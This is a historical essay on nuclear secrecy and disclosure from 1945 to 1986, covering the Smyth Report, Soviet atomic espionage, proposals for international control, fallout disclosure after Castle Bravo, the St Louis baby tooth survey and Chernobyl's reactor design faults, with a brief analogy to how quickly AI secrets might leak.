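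The science writer Daniel Garisto reports in a history for the American Physical Society that by the end of October the four main project sites had agreed to send people to meet senators three times a week. TIME's *The Atomic Age* described a House committee flooded with protests, and scientists who talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown. Truman withdrew his support before the end of November. On 20 December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a bill that put a civilian commission in charge and promised "the dissemination of scientific and technical information relating to atomic energy". Groves thought the bill too weak on security, according to a history from Y-12, one of the Oak Ridge plants. Atomic Archive notes that he also objected to leaving the weapons in civilian hands.

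The scientists got most of what they wanted on control and much less on secrecy. In February 1946 news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and Congress tightened the bill's secrecy provisions. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. It created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and Restricted Data, the category the government would use in 1979 to seek an injunction against a magazine. Groves had set the limits of the Smyth Report as a stopgap until Congress acted. When Congress was slow to pass a law, he convened a committee of scientists in November 1945 to consider what else to release. The Act replaced these temporary arrangements with a permanent rule of secrecy.

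### Did the report help the Soviet Union?

Smyth said nothing in print about the decision to publish until 1962, when he was the American governor on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency. He defended it by arguing that scientists had understood the basic principles before the project got under way, including every method of separating uranium that it later used, and that Hiroshima then revealed that a bomb was possible. In his view, any large industrial country could therefore build one eventually, and the government only had to weigh public understanding against the time that secrecy might gain. Smyth thought this time was short and that nobody could estimate how much the report had reduced it. He noted that the United States had released no official information about the hydrogen bomb, yet the Soviet Union had built one quickly.

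Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission called the report "a serious breach of security" in 1947. In 1952 Eisenhower, then president-elect, complained that it gave the exact locations of the plants. Others had objected from the start to Groves's assumption that the details needed protecting more than the overall picture. Knowing which methods worked helps a country that has not yet chosen one, and it can find the details once it starts. Groves thought rivals could learn which methods had worked from newspapers anyway. The French chemist Bertrand Goldschmidt, who took part in both the wartime work and the French programme, considered the report "invaluable for any country launching into atomic work" because it showed which approaches could succeed. He still thought publication wise on balance, since complete silence would have led to leaks.

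The Soviet government took the report seriously. Printers had set a Russian translation in type by mid-November 1945, and a railway publishing house issued about 30,000 copies at the end of January 1946. Scientists and engineers in the Soviet project consulted it on several problems. A copy also reached a labour camp, where Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn had it for two nights. He later lectured on it to fellow prisoners in a Moscow jail.

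The Americans had published a general blueprint that a highly organised state could use, though not enough to build a bomb, according to Shepherd Express' review of Michael Gordin's *Red Cloud at Dawn*. Von Hippel points out that Soviet spies supplied much of what was missing, including the design of the Nagasaki bomb. Moscow claimed in 1946 that its agents in Canada had obtained little that was not in "the well-known pamphlets of the American Smyth", as TIME's *Espionage Red Faces* reported, but it was trying to play down the spying. The published report probably had one advantage over stolen papers, because a government could give it to every engineer but had to restrict stolen papers to a few trusted people to protect its sources.

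Smyth wrote that learning about the spies had removed any doubt he had about publishing. The spying makes it less likely that the report changed much for the Soviet Union, but it does not justify the decision to publish, because officials in August 1945 did not know how much the spies had taken, as Smyth partly acknowledged. His hydrogen bomb example suggests that an established weapons programme could manage without American publications, but a country starting out in 1945 had more to gain from them. He also wrote that a delay of "a few months, or even a year or two" no longer seemed important. The American monopoly lasted only four years, so another year or two would have lengthened it by a quarter or a half. Smyth did not discuss whether a longer monopoly would have been worth having.

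### The sentence that disappeared

A well-known story holds that the censors alerted Soviet scientists to the xenon effect by trying to hide it. The Army's August printing contained a sentence about an unforeseen "poisoning" effect that "very nearly prevents operation of the Hanford piles", meaning the reactors. Groves had considered this a borderline secret, and someone removed the sentence before the Princeton edition appeared in September. Smyth listed xenon among the secrets he had kept, but he was only partly right, because the first printing revealed the problem without naming the element. In 1948 the American physicist Arnold Kramish examined the Russian translation. Its translators said they had followed the Princeton edition, but their text included the removed sentence word for word. Kramish concluded that at least one Soviet specialist had studied the report in great detail and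 that the information "most certainly has been compromised".

Kramish's evidence shows that the translators had the sentence and had used more than one text. It does not show that they noticed the cut or took the problem more seriously because of it. They may have started translating the August printing and later revised their work to match the Princeton edition, leaving the sentence in by accident. They could also have found it elsewhere, because the British government's 1945 edition and an American government reprint as late as 1947 both included it. A reactor designer who read that an unexpected effect had nearly stopped Hanford would hardly have needed the deletion to see that the effect was important. The deletion failed to protect the secret, but the claim that it attracted Soviet attention is only a plausible guess.

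### Would Congress have debated civilian control anyway?

Smyth argued that the report's main benefit was making an informed public debate possible. He found it hard to see how the debates over civilian control and the Baruch Plan (the American proposal for international control) could have taken place with less information. Even so, he thought the available information was nearer to "the minimum necessary than to the maximum desirable".

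The history of the Act suggests that he overstated the case. The government needed a law to set up any commission, so Congress would have had to take up the subject anyway. The scientists who fought the May-Johnson bill knew about the bomb from their own work and had begun complaining about Army secrecy during the war. They also had a network, because the Army had brought them together in a few large laboratories. They objected mainly to military control and to the penalties for talking, and a senator could understand both objections without knowing how uranium is enriched.

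Congress also wanted to know how powerful the bomb had been at Hiroshima, which the report could not cover because Smyth's text had been final since 31 July, a week before the bombing. In February 1946 Alexander de Seversky, a well-known aviator, argued in *Reader's Digest* that people had greatly exaggerated the bomb's power, and that about 200 bombers carrying incendiaries could have done the same damage to the city. As Jones (1985) recounts in *Manhattan*, the Senate committee drafting the Act called him to a hearing on 15 February, along with officers who had surveyed the ruins. General Thomas Farrell put the figure at at least 703 bombers.

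The report probably helped the scientists and journalists who explained the bomb more than it helped legislators. Truman had ordered that nothing new be released, and the report set out what project scientists could still legally say. It also gave journalists and other scientists the same official account. Without it, the scientists who went to Washington would have had to argue without technical facts or risk prosecution by supplying them.

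## Secrecy towards the Soviet Union, 1943–1949

Soviet intelligence had been following the atomic bomb project for almost four years when the Smyth Report described it to the American public in August 1945. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, had sent Moscow a summary of British findings on how to build a bomb. Ord notes that the Soviets may have had these findings slightly before American scientists did. Truman got a full account of the project only in April 1945, after he became president.

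General Groves wanted to keep the project secret from Congress as well as from foreign spies. He feared that legislators would cut off its funding if they learned how much it cost, or would put its leaders through hostile investigations after the war. According to Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, which *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* summarises, the security staff largely succeeded in hiding the project from Germany, its allies and the American public, but failed to stop Soviet spying. Groves later told Congress that his staff had concentrated on leaks and indiscretions rather than on disloyalty.

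Worrying about Congress may have drawn effort away from catching spies, but the failure to catch them had other causes too. Army intelligence and the FBI shared the job and were hostile to each other. Many of the world's best scientists sympathised with the Soviet Union, and the project needed at least some of them. The Soviet Union was also an ally, and the United States was sending it vast amounts of goods and industrial information. The United States even agreed to a Soviet request for a kilogram of purified uranium, though it deliberately sent impure uranium.

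### What the spies passed on

Fewer than one in a thousand of the Manhattan Project's employees spied for the Soviet Union, but they passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. The physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall were the most important. Ord and *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describe what each of the main spies supplied:

| Spy | Position | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | German physicist in the British team, at Los Alamos from August 1944 | Detailed documents on the implosion bomb; data on separating uranium with magnets |
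| Theodore Hall | American physicist at Los Alamos | A description of the implosion bomb; methods for purifying plutonium and separating uranium |
| David Greenglass | Machinist at Los Alamos | Details of the explosive lenses and the initiator; a piece of the trigger |
| George Koval | Radiation officer at Oak Ridge | Details of the initiator |
| Russell McNutt | Engineer | Plant designs for Oak Ridge |
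| Alan Nunn May | British physicist in Canada | Data on a Canadian reactor; tiny samples of enriched uranium |

The lenses are explosive charges shaped to direct a blast inwards. The initiator, at the centre of the bomb, releases neutrons to start the chain reaction.

Some of the most useful information was much simpler than a blueprint. Soviet physicists had considered only reactors with uranium spread evenly through the moderator, and had calculated in 1940 that these would need enriched uranium. In March 1943 they learned from a spy, possibly Fuchs, that reactors could run on natural uranium. They then considered other layouts and almost immediately found one that worked, with lumps of uranium spaced through the moderator. They also learned that such a reactor would make plutonium, which would work in a bomb.

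Most of the spies acted from political conviction. Hall was 19 when he approached a Soviet representative in New York in 1944. According to a former KGB officer's notes from the agency's archives, Hall explained that the Soviet Union should keep up with the work so that nobody could blackmail it at a peace conference.

### The test of August 1949 and the forecasts

The first Soviet bomb, which exploded in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949, was a copy of the plutonium bomb that the Americans had tested in New Mexico four years earlier. Two spies had supplied the design. Having two sources reassured the Soviet scientists that the FBI had not planted a false design, which mattered because the project's leaders had reason to fear execution if the test failed.

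The stolen design also weakened an American attempt to control materials. Groves had tried to buy up the world's uranium, and by the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90 percent of the high-grade ore. Separating enough uranium-235 from the Soviet Union's poor ore for a simple gun-type bomb would have been slow and expensive. The same ore was good enough to make plutonium, but a plutonium bomb needs implosion, which was much harder to design.

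The Soviet government kept the test secret to avoid giving the Americans a reason to speed up their own programme. But on 3 September an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive debris on its filters, and Truman announced the test on 23 September. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of documents on the episode for the National Security Archive, thinks Stalin was probably stunned, because he did not know the Americans had a detection system.

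American intelligence analysts did not expect the Soviet Union to test a bomb as early as August 1949. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) recounts that in October 1946 they predicted a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. Further analysis made the forecast more precise but less accurate, and by July 1948 they considered mid-1950 the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable. The CIA repeated this forecast five days before the test and, Burr found, again on 20 September, three weeks after it. The agency's director told Congress that the error was only "a few months", which was true of the earliest date but not of the most probable one.

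Groves's estimate was less accurate. From November 1945 he usually said that the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of early attempts to put nuclear weapons under international control. Bush and Conant had told the Secretary of War in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Groves could win arguments about the timeline by pointing out that his opponents lacked secret information. His confidence rested largely on the effort to corner the uranium supply, which was also secret, so few people could question his estimate.

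The CIA's analysts made a similar mistake about uranium, despite evidence against it. In early 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made three to five tons a year. Chemists use such calcium to extract uranium metal from ore, and 30 tons was enough for up to 60 tons of uranium. Known Soviet reserves could not support a programme of that size, so the analysts, who trusted the pre-war geological surveys, concluded that the programme was going badly. They did not know that the Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Urals.

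### How much time the spying saved

Historians disagree about how much the spies sped up the Soviet bomb. David Holloway, a leading historian of the programme, estimated that without them the Soviet Union could have built one by 1951 or 1952, which implies a saving of two to three years. Ord reports the common estimate of one to two years. Richard Rhodes, his main source, chose two, chiefly because the Soviets learned about plutonium in March 1943 and would otherwise not have learned about it until August 1945. Michael Gordin thinks the Soviets may have saved no time, because they checked the stolen data so laboriously, although he grants that they "surely saved much uncertainty". *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* replies that checking a design is usually easier than inventing one. That seems right, but the paper also treats Holloway's figure as an informed guess.

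The shortage of uranium makes it difficult to calculate how much time the spies saved the Soviets. In 1943 the Soviets had only a couple of tonnes, while a graphite reactor needed about 50. Igor Kurchatov, who led their programme, said that uranium captured in Germany brought forward their first plutonium reactor by about a year, which is as much time as some historians think all the spies saved. The programme also had only about 20 scientists in 1943, and Stalin did not make it a crash programme until August 1945. Holloway believes that the intelligence would have helped more if Soviet leaders had taken it more seriously during the war. In 1946 Soviet engineers were still struggling to build an experimental reactor and to separate uranium on a large scale. They could not use a bomb design until they had the plutonium, so without the spies they might have done some of the design work while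 they waited for it.

Even a difference of a year or two in when the Soviet Union got the bomb may have mattered. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed to one in 1950, partly because he thought his bomb would deter the Americans from intervening. He had other reasons too, and nobody can say what he would have done without the successful test.

### Bohr's case for telling Moscow first

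Niels Bohr, who had escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and joined the British team, wanted the Allies to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project. He proposed this to Churchill in May 1944, set out his reasoning in a memorandum in July, and raised it with Roosevelt in August. He expected an arms race after the war and thought that only international control could prevent it. Control would require countries to exchange information freely and to trust a common guarantee of their security. He therefore wanted talks to begin before anyone used the bomb, while the Soviet Union was still an ally. The memorandum did not explain how inspection would work or what would happen to existing weapons.

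Churchill opposed concessions to the Soviets and thought the bomb could keep them in check. He wrote that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens. Ord writes that Bohr convinced Roosevelt, but Zaidi and Dafoe find that Bohr only thought he had, and that their meeting mainly led Roosevelt to see him as a possible security risk. The secret memorandum that Roosevelt and Churchill signed in September 1944 supports Zaidi and Dafoe's account. It rejected telling the world about the bomb and called for inquiries into Bohr's activities.

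In hindsight, the Allies had little to lose from Bohr's plan, because spies were already telling Moscow about the project, but Roosevelt and Churchill did not know that. The plan might have shown good faith, but Ord is unsure how much it would have done to prevent the Cold War, or whether it was wise given the information available in 1944.

The Franck Report, written by Chicago scientists in June 1945, warned that secrecy could not last. It predicted that Soviet scientists, who had understood the basic facts in 1940, would retrace the American work within a few years. It concluded that American safety would depend on an international agreement, and that dropping the bomb on Japan without warning would destroy the trust needed to reach one. It proposed first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of many countries. A panel of Oppenheimer, Fermi,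 Lawrence and Arthur Compton considered several kinds of demonstration that month and reluctantly decided that none would make Japan surrender. At Potsdam in July, Truman avoided telling Stalin clearly about the bomb.

Bohr took his case to the public in June 1950 in an open letter to the United Nations. He reproduced parts of his wartime memoranda and called for an "open world", in which people and information could move freely between countries. He argued that this openness would create the confidence needed for any agreement on weapons. But the Soviet Union already had the bomb, and the Korean War began a little over two weeks later.

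### Two plans for international control

The most detailed American plan came from a committee that the State Department set up in January 1946 under Dean Acheson, the department's second-ranking official, and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. Oppenheimer did most of the drafting. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, published in March, assumed that inspectors alone could not stop countries from cheating. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own the world's uranium and run the mines and every plant that could help make a bomb. Countries could operate power reactors with "denatured" fuel, which had been altered so that it would not readily explode. Other scientists, and Groves, soon pointed out that denaturing could not be relied on.

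The published plan, *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), proposed that the United States release information in stages. During the talks at the United Nations, the United States would disclose enough for other countries to judge whether the plan was workable. It would disclose more as the proposed international Authority needed it for research and planning, with a minimum rate set by agreement. Oppenheimer and his colleagues warned that too cautious a release might prevent the Authority from being created. The United States would hand over its bombs last, and the plan did not specify when it would stop making them.

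Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch changed it to leave more of the mining to private companies, punish violators swiftly and remove the Security Council veto on atomic matters. His version also required a survey of Soviet resources before the United States had to reveal anything comparable. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviets' only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of their progress and of their uranium, and that the plan asked them to give up both immediately. Zaidi and Dafoe call this sequence a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could have learned about the Soviet programme and then withdrawn.

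Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order on 19 June 1946, five days after Baruch's speech. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and only later work out how to enforce the ban. He also insisted on keeping the veto. In December the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council prevented their adoption.

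Neither inspecting first nor disarming first was safe for both countries. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them where to bomb Soviet plants, while immediate disarmament would have deprived the United States of its main counter to the much larger Soviet army. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure had several causes, each sufficient on its own. The two governments were already quarrelling over Eastern Europe and Iran, and the Canadian spy scandal of February 1946 had reduced American support for cooperation. Many American officials also saw little need for concessions because they expected to keep the nuclear monopoly for years.

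### What secrecy did to American policy

Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy gave power to whoever controlled the information and led to worse decisions, even inside the government. In January 1946 military planners called for 196 atomic bombs, 98 of them as a reserve. At the end of that year the United States had about seven. The Joint Chiefs of Staff complained officially that Groves was withholding intelligence from them. Truman was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him in 1947 how small the stockpile was. These cases are better evidence of the harm secrecy did than the failure of the talks, because these officials needed the figures for their work. Zaidi and Dafoe also note an exception, which is that secret talks can let leaders make concessions that a hostile public would punish.

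Public opinion affected policy throughout. Domestic pressure led Truman to commit to international control in late 1945 before his Secretary of State had sought anything in return, and Baruch worried about small changes in support for his plan. Yet much of the public believed that there was a single "atomic secret" and that the Soviets could build a bomb once they had it. Scientists had limited success explaining that building a bomb mostly takes industry and skill. Groves and other opponents of international control kept talking about the secret, which made spies and leaks seem more decisive than they were.

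Polls from the time show that the public was confused, but not always worse informed than the experts. In September 1945 about 70 percent of Americans did not want to share the secret, and 90 percent thought the country could not keep it for long. On the second point they were closer to the truth than Groves. By October 1947 about 60 percent believed that the Soviet Union was already making bombs in quantity, which was at least two years too early. Some officials preferred the public to know less about the bomb's effects. A Joint Chiefs report warned that impressing the horrors of atomic war on democratic peoples could endanger security if people in police states remained unaware of them.

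### Would openness have changed Stalin's mind?

The evidence suggests that no amount of American openness would have stopped the Soviet bomb. Stalin ordered the crash programme in August 1945, before the Americans had a plan for him to accept or reject. He did not seem to fear an arms race, refused to allow foreign inspectors into the country and saw scientific exchange as a way to extract American knowledge. He would have learned little from Bohr's proposal, since his spies had already reported the project. Gromyko said forty years later that he was sure Stalin would never have given up his bomb.

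Documents from Stalin's archive, discussed in David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center), fit this view. In October 1946 a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. Stalin then told an American journalist that "strict international control was necessary", and in November he approved a proposal for special inspection bodies. Holloway cautions that this does not mean Stalin thought an agreement possible or desirable. Stalin also wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly, and sounding reasonable helped him do that.

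Zaidi and Dafoe also doubt that better-informed policymaking would have brought agreement. They think agreement would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or less conflict over Europe and Asia. They admit that this is a single case and that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. Most of the evidence about Stalin comes from after Hiroshima, so it is weaker evidence against Bohr's proposal to hold talks while the Soviet programme was still small. If Stalin was determined to have the bomb, secrecy could only have delayed him, and the spies shortened that delay. The case for openness at home does not depend on Stalin, because American officials and voters had to make decisions whatever he wanted.

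### How fast secrets leak between rivals

Ord infers from the spies' success that even a group with security as tight as Los Alamos would lose its key ideas to rivals roughly two months to two years after each breakthrough. A leading AI developer would then have little time to work on safety after reaching a powerful system, so he argues that safety work has to happen alongside capabilities research. He acknowledges that only the Soviets spied this well and that they could recruit from communist sympathisers in many countries, but he still expects spying to be very effective and hard to prevent.

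His estimate concerns ideas rather than finished weapons. The Soviets had the implosion design in 1945 but did not test a bomb until 1949, because they also needed uranium, reactors and a large industry. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* similarly argues that stolen ideas will matter less in AI if progress comes mainly from using more computing power. But computing power would be less of an obstacle to rivals who stole a model's weights or used distillation.

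## Information about radiation and reactor accidents, from Hiroshima to Chernobyl

If telling the public about nuclear technology improves decisions, the effect should be easiest to find with information about its hazards, because citizens can act on that information and it is less useful to rivals than bomb designs are.

### Groves and radiation sickness, 1945

Eleven days after the bombing of Hiroshima, Michihiko Hachiya, a doctor in the city, noticed that patients who had seemed to be recovering were losing their hair and bleeding under the skin. Some soon died. Their blood contained very few white cells, and on 26 August he posted a notice about radiation sickness at his hospital. On 25 August, General Groves had telephoned a surgeon at Oak Ridge who had no expertise in radiation. *A Very Pleasant Way to Die*, by the historian Sean Malloy, quotes the transcript. Groves wanted to hear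 that reports of delayed deaths were "a good dose of propaganda", and the surgeon went along, blaming "good old thermal burns". Groves said the reports bothered him only because they might create sympathy for the Japanese. An Associated Press article worried him most, because it suggested that American laboratories had known about these effects before the bombing.

Groves had already sent survey teams to Japan. They disproved rumours that the two cities would be uninhabitable for decades, but confirmed that radiation from the explosions had caused delayed illness and death. On 28 November he told the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) that no radioactivity remained in either city, and called this "a very positive 'none.'" He said that radiation had killed relatively few people, and that doctors considered death from radiation "a very pleasant way to die".

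The last remark was absurd, given what Hachiya had seen. Groves's claim about the ruins was better founded, because both bombs had exploded high in the air, which leaves far less contamination than an explosion on the ground. When a senator asked about a bomb that exploded on or near the ground, Groves answered that it would cause a considerable number of radioactive casualties and effects lasting for months. So the main danger of fallout, the radioactive debris that falls from the cloud of an explosion, was on the public record more than eight years before fallout became widely known.

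Wellerstein finds that the radiation reports from Japan, which Groves denied, had surprised him and the project's other leaders, who had assumed that blast and fire would kill anyone close enough to die of radiation. But the project's doctors had learned a good deal about radiation from wartime studies of animals and people. Malloy shows that hardly any of this information reached Truman, Stimson or the Secretary of State, James Byrnes, before they decided to use the bomb. He thinks it might have changed how they discussed using the bomb, though he grants that nobody can be sure. He also suggests that sharing the information could have helped the Japanese care for survivors.

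### Castle Bravo, 1 March 1954

The United States tested its largest hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, which it governed as a United Nations trust territory. Planners expected the test, called Castle Bravo, to yield six megatons, the energy of six million tons of TNT. It yielded fifteen, about a thousand times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. According to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), the government still keeps secret exactly how its scientists got the yield wrong.

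The unexpected yield only partly explains Castle Bravo's fallout. Wellerstein (2013), in *Castle Bravo revisited*, explains that about ten of the fifteen megatons came from fission, which creates most of the radioactive material, and that the bomb exploded on a coral reef. The fireball sucked up pieces of coral heavy enough to fall back while still intensely radioactive. A hydrogen bomb test in 1952 had produced much the same contamination, but the wind blew it over open sea and the only monitors seem to have been on islands, so many planners believed that test had caused very little fallout.

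The Atomic Energy Commission called Bravo a "routine atomic test", according to the Future of Life Institute's *experiment in annihilation*. Fallout badly sickened people on Rongelap, 110 miles away. The Americans evacuated 236 islanders, and 28 of their own servicemen from another island. The islanders had waited two days while debris fell on them, although Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman, later claimed they had left "immediately". In April, Marshallese representatives petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests or, failing that, to provide safety instruction and compensation. American officials replied that there was no medical reason to expect permanent effects on the islanders' health. They were wrong, and some of the islands remained uninhabitable for years. Wellerstein attributes such reassurances partly to honest ignorance and partly to a wish to appear in control.

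A Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, made the accident public. It had been 14 miles outside the danger area marked on US Navy charts. The Navy had drawn that area to keep foreign observers away, not to protect health. When the boat reached port on 14 March, all 23 of its crew had radiation sickness, and one of them died in September. Shops sold hundreds of pounds of the boat's tuna before health officials could find it. According to the history of science magazine Distillations, the physicist Yasushi Nishiwaki wrote to the Americans to ask which radioactive elements were in the ash on the boat, but never got a reply. American specialists sent to Japan also refused, for security reasons, to tell the crew's doctors what was in the ash. In July the State Department learned of three radioactive tuna at a cannery on the American West Coast and decided not to tell even its own embassy in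 Tokyo.

The security concern about the ash was real, because debris can reveal how a bomb works. In *Regarding the Nature of the Fallout Path of the Hydrogen Bomb* (August 1955), the Soviet scientist N. M. Emanuel scaled up measurements from a small Soviet test to estimate how much fallout different types of bomb would have left at Bikini. He then compared his estimates with the radiation figures the Americans had published by then. The estimate for an explosion powered almost entirely by fission matched closely, so he concluded that Bravo had contained a large quantity of fissile material. The physicist Joseph Rotblat had reached a similar conclusion in a British journal.

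Even so, secrecy greatly burdened the doctors and protected very little. Japan had no atomic secrecy law, and the composition of the ash soon became public there. The Soviet Union did not need ash from the boat either. Kurchatov, Baranov and colleagues (1955), in *On the Properties of the Atomic Bombs Detonated on the Marshall Islands*, analysed American tests from debris they had collected from the atmosphere.

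### Eleven months to explain fallout

The National Security Archive describes Strauss's press conference of 31 March 1954 as generally misleading, although he alarmed the public by admitting that a hydrogen bomb could "take out a city". By December his staff had prepared a detailed statement on fallout. In a letter to Eisenhower that month, Strauss (1954) complained of sensational leaks and recommended that the government "put the full facts forward with frankness". But he had already agreed to wait, because the Secretary of State wanted to finish negotiations over NATO first.

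The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 235th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records other reasons for delaying the announcement. On 3 February 1955 the Secretary of Defense worried about alarming the public, and a former budget director feared that people would demand more money for civil defence (shelters and evacuation plans). Eisenhower replied that his administration had "woefully underplayed" civil defence and that the real answer was an informed and disciplined citizenry. He was also anxious to publish before the British, who were about to release their own statement. The council approved publication but told other departments to say nothing more until officials had studied the psychological effect.

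Ralph Lapp, a physicist outside the commission, used unclassified information to estimate in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a single hydrogen bomb would endanger about 10,000 square miles downwind. The commission published its own report roughly a week later, on 15 February, and estimated that Bravo had dangerously contaminated about 7,000 square miles. *Fall-Out* (1955), a newsletter from the Federation of American Scientists, described the gradual release of facts over the previous year as "a long, slow double-take".

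The official report, *The Effects of High-Yield Nuclear Explosions* (Strauss, 1955), explained that being on the ground floor of a wooden house would halve a person's radiation exposure. A basement would cut it to about a tenth, and a cellar under three feet of earth to one five-thousandth. Civil defence officials had been asking for such a statement for months. Most newspapers found the news grim but thought it better to have the facts. A government working group that studied foreign reactions found no need to keep postponing announcements about weapons effects. Fear of panic had been one of the main arguments for delay, but no panic occurred.

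The commission was less frank about its own tests. It reported that the average American had received about as much radiation from all nuclear explosions as from one chest X-ray, and that the amounts of radioactive strontium were insignificant. That average hid large differences between places and people, and the commission was judging the safety of its own tests. Later in the decade, Henry Cabot Lodge warned Washington from the United Nations in *Telegram 1259 From USUN* that calling the risk "negligible" had become counter-productive. He recommended publishing worldwide fallout figures promptly and regularly, because some of the fear came from a lack of facts.

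Scientists outside the commission made it harder to dismiss the risk. In 1957 the geneticist Edward Lewis, at the California Institute of Technology, compared leukaemia in four groups of people exposed to radiation, including survivors of the atomic bombings and radiologists. He argued that the risk rose in proportion to the dose and found no sign of a safe threshold. If he was right, exposing a whole population to even a tiny average dose would cause some deaths.

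### The St Louis Baby Tooth Survey

In December 1958 the Greater St Louis Citizens' Committee for Nuclear Information, a group of scientists and residents in St Louis, Missouri, began asking parents for their children's milk teeth. It wanted to measure the strontium-90 in them. Strontium-90 is a fission product that behaves chemically like calcium. It falls on grass, cows eat the grass, and children who drink the milk build the strontium into their bones and teeth. A milk tooth takes up most of its strontium before birth and in infancy, so a scientist who knows the child's date of birth can tell roughly when the strontium arrived, even though the child loses the tooth about six or more years later.

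Parents sent each tooth with a card recording the child's birth date, where the mother had lived during pregnancy, and whether the child had been breastfed or bottle-fed. The child received a badge that read "I gave my tooth to science". Researchers sorted the teeth by type and birth date, then tested them in batches because one tooth contained too little strontium to measure. By 1970 the survey had collected about 320,000 teeth.

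Louise Reiss, the physician who directed the survey, published its first results in *Science* in November 1961. They showed strontium-90 rising in children born in the early 1950s as testing increased. Later measurements found roughly 50 times as much in children born around 1963 as in those born before large-scale testing, and the level fell in children born after atmospheric testing declined. The survey measured exposure rather than disease, so it did not show that strontium had made any child ill. But it gave the public a measurement independent of the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission's own strontium study, Project Sunshine, had secretly collected bones from dead infants, often without asking their parents.

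### How much did public pressure explain the 1963 treaty?

Calls for an end to testing began within weeks of Bravo. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed a "standstill agreement" on 2 April 1954. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected a moratorium by the end of the month, arguing that the United States was ahead in weapons technology and that the Soviet Union might catch up by cheating. In early 1955 neither Eisenhower nor the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, showed much interest in a ban. The three nuclear powers stopped testing in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States followed. More nuclear explosions took place in 1962 than in any other year, despite years of publicity about fallout.

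In Moscow on 5 August 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Fear of fallout could explain why the treaty still allowed underground tests, which release far less radioactivity into the air, but the difficulty of verifying a complete ban could explain it equally well. Aircraft and ground stations could detect atmospheric tests from abroad, as the Americans had done in 1949, whereas seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. A complete ban would have needed inspectors on Soviet territory, and in early 1963 the Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year while the Soviet Union offered no more than three. Leaving out underground tests allowed both governments to avoid that dispute.

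Public concern helps explain why Western leaders kept offering to ban atmospheric nuclear tests, but it does little to explain why the Soviet government accepted when it did. Soviet citizens had no independent press or legislature through which to demand a ban. Eisenhower proposed one in April 1959, and the Western powers did so again in August 1962, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, refused until July 1963. By then the Cuban missile crisis had brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war, and Khrushchev's quarrel with China had become open. The American and Soviet governments also hoped a ban would make it harder for other countries to develop nuclear weapons.

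Fallout did matter to the American debate. In a televised speech on 26 July, President Kennedy gave four reasons for the treaty and put freedom from fallout second, after reducing international tension. He spoke of children with cancer in their bones and leukaemia in their blood. He probably would not have made that argument if nobody had challenged the commission's assurances. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, though nobody can say how many votes his argument changed, or how much of the concern about fallout came from the tooth survey.

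The treaty greatly reduced new fallout, although France and China did not sign it and continued atmospheric tests for years. It did not stop weapons development. The United States conducted more tests after signing it than before, and nearly all the later tests were underground. People who had learned about fallout mainly demanded protection from it, which they largely got. In 1949, however, public knowledge had pushed policy toward building a new weapon, when news of a possible hydrogen bomb got out. Wellerstein found that popular demand for the bomb then left Truman little choice but to approve it (discussed in Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023, *Roundtable Review 15-11*).

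### What Chernobyl's operators did not know

On 26 April 1986 the operators of the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine pressed the emergency shutdown button on their fourth reactor, and within seconds a power surge destroyed it. The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet type that used graphite to slow neutrons and water to carry away heat. Two design faults contributed to the surge.

The first involved the cooling water, which absorbs some neutrons. When the water boils, the steam absorbs fewer, leaving more to split uranium, so the power rises and boils more water. In many other reactors the water also slows the neutrons, which helps them split uranium, so losing water weakens the chain reaction. In an RBMK, graphite keeps slowing the neutrons even as the water boils. This feedback was especially dangerous at low power, and the operators were running the reactor at low power to test its electrical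 equipment.

The control rods had another fault. These rods absorb neutrons and shut the reactor down when they drop into it, but each had a length of graphite below its absorbing part. When a rod was fully withdrawn, there was water beneath the graphite. As the rod started to descend, the graphite displaced this water, which strengthened the chain reaction at the bottom of the reactor for a few seconds. If most of the rods were out, as they were that night, the shutdown could begin with an increase in power.

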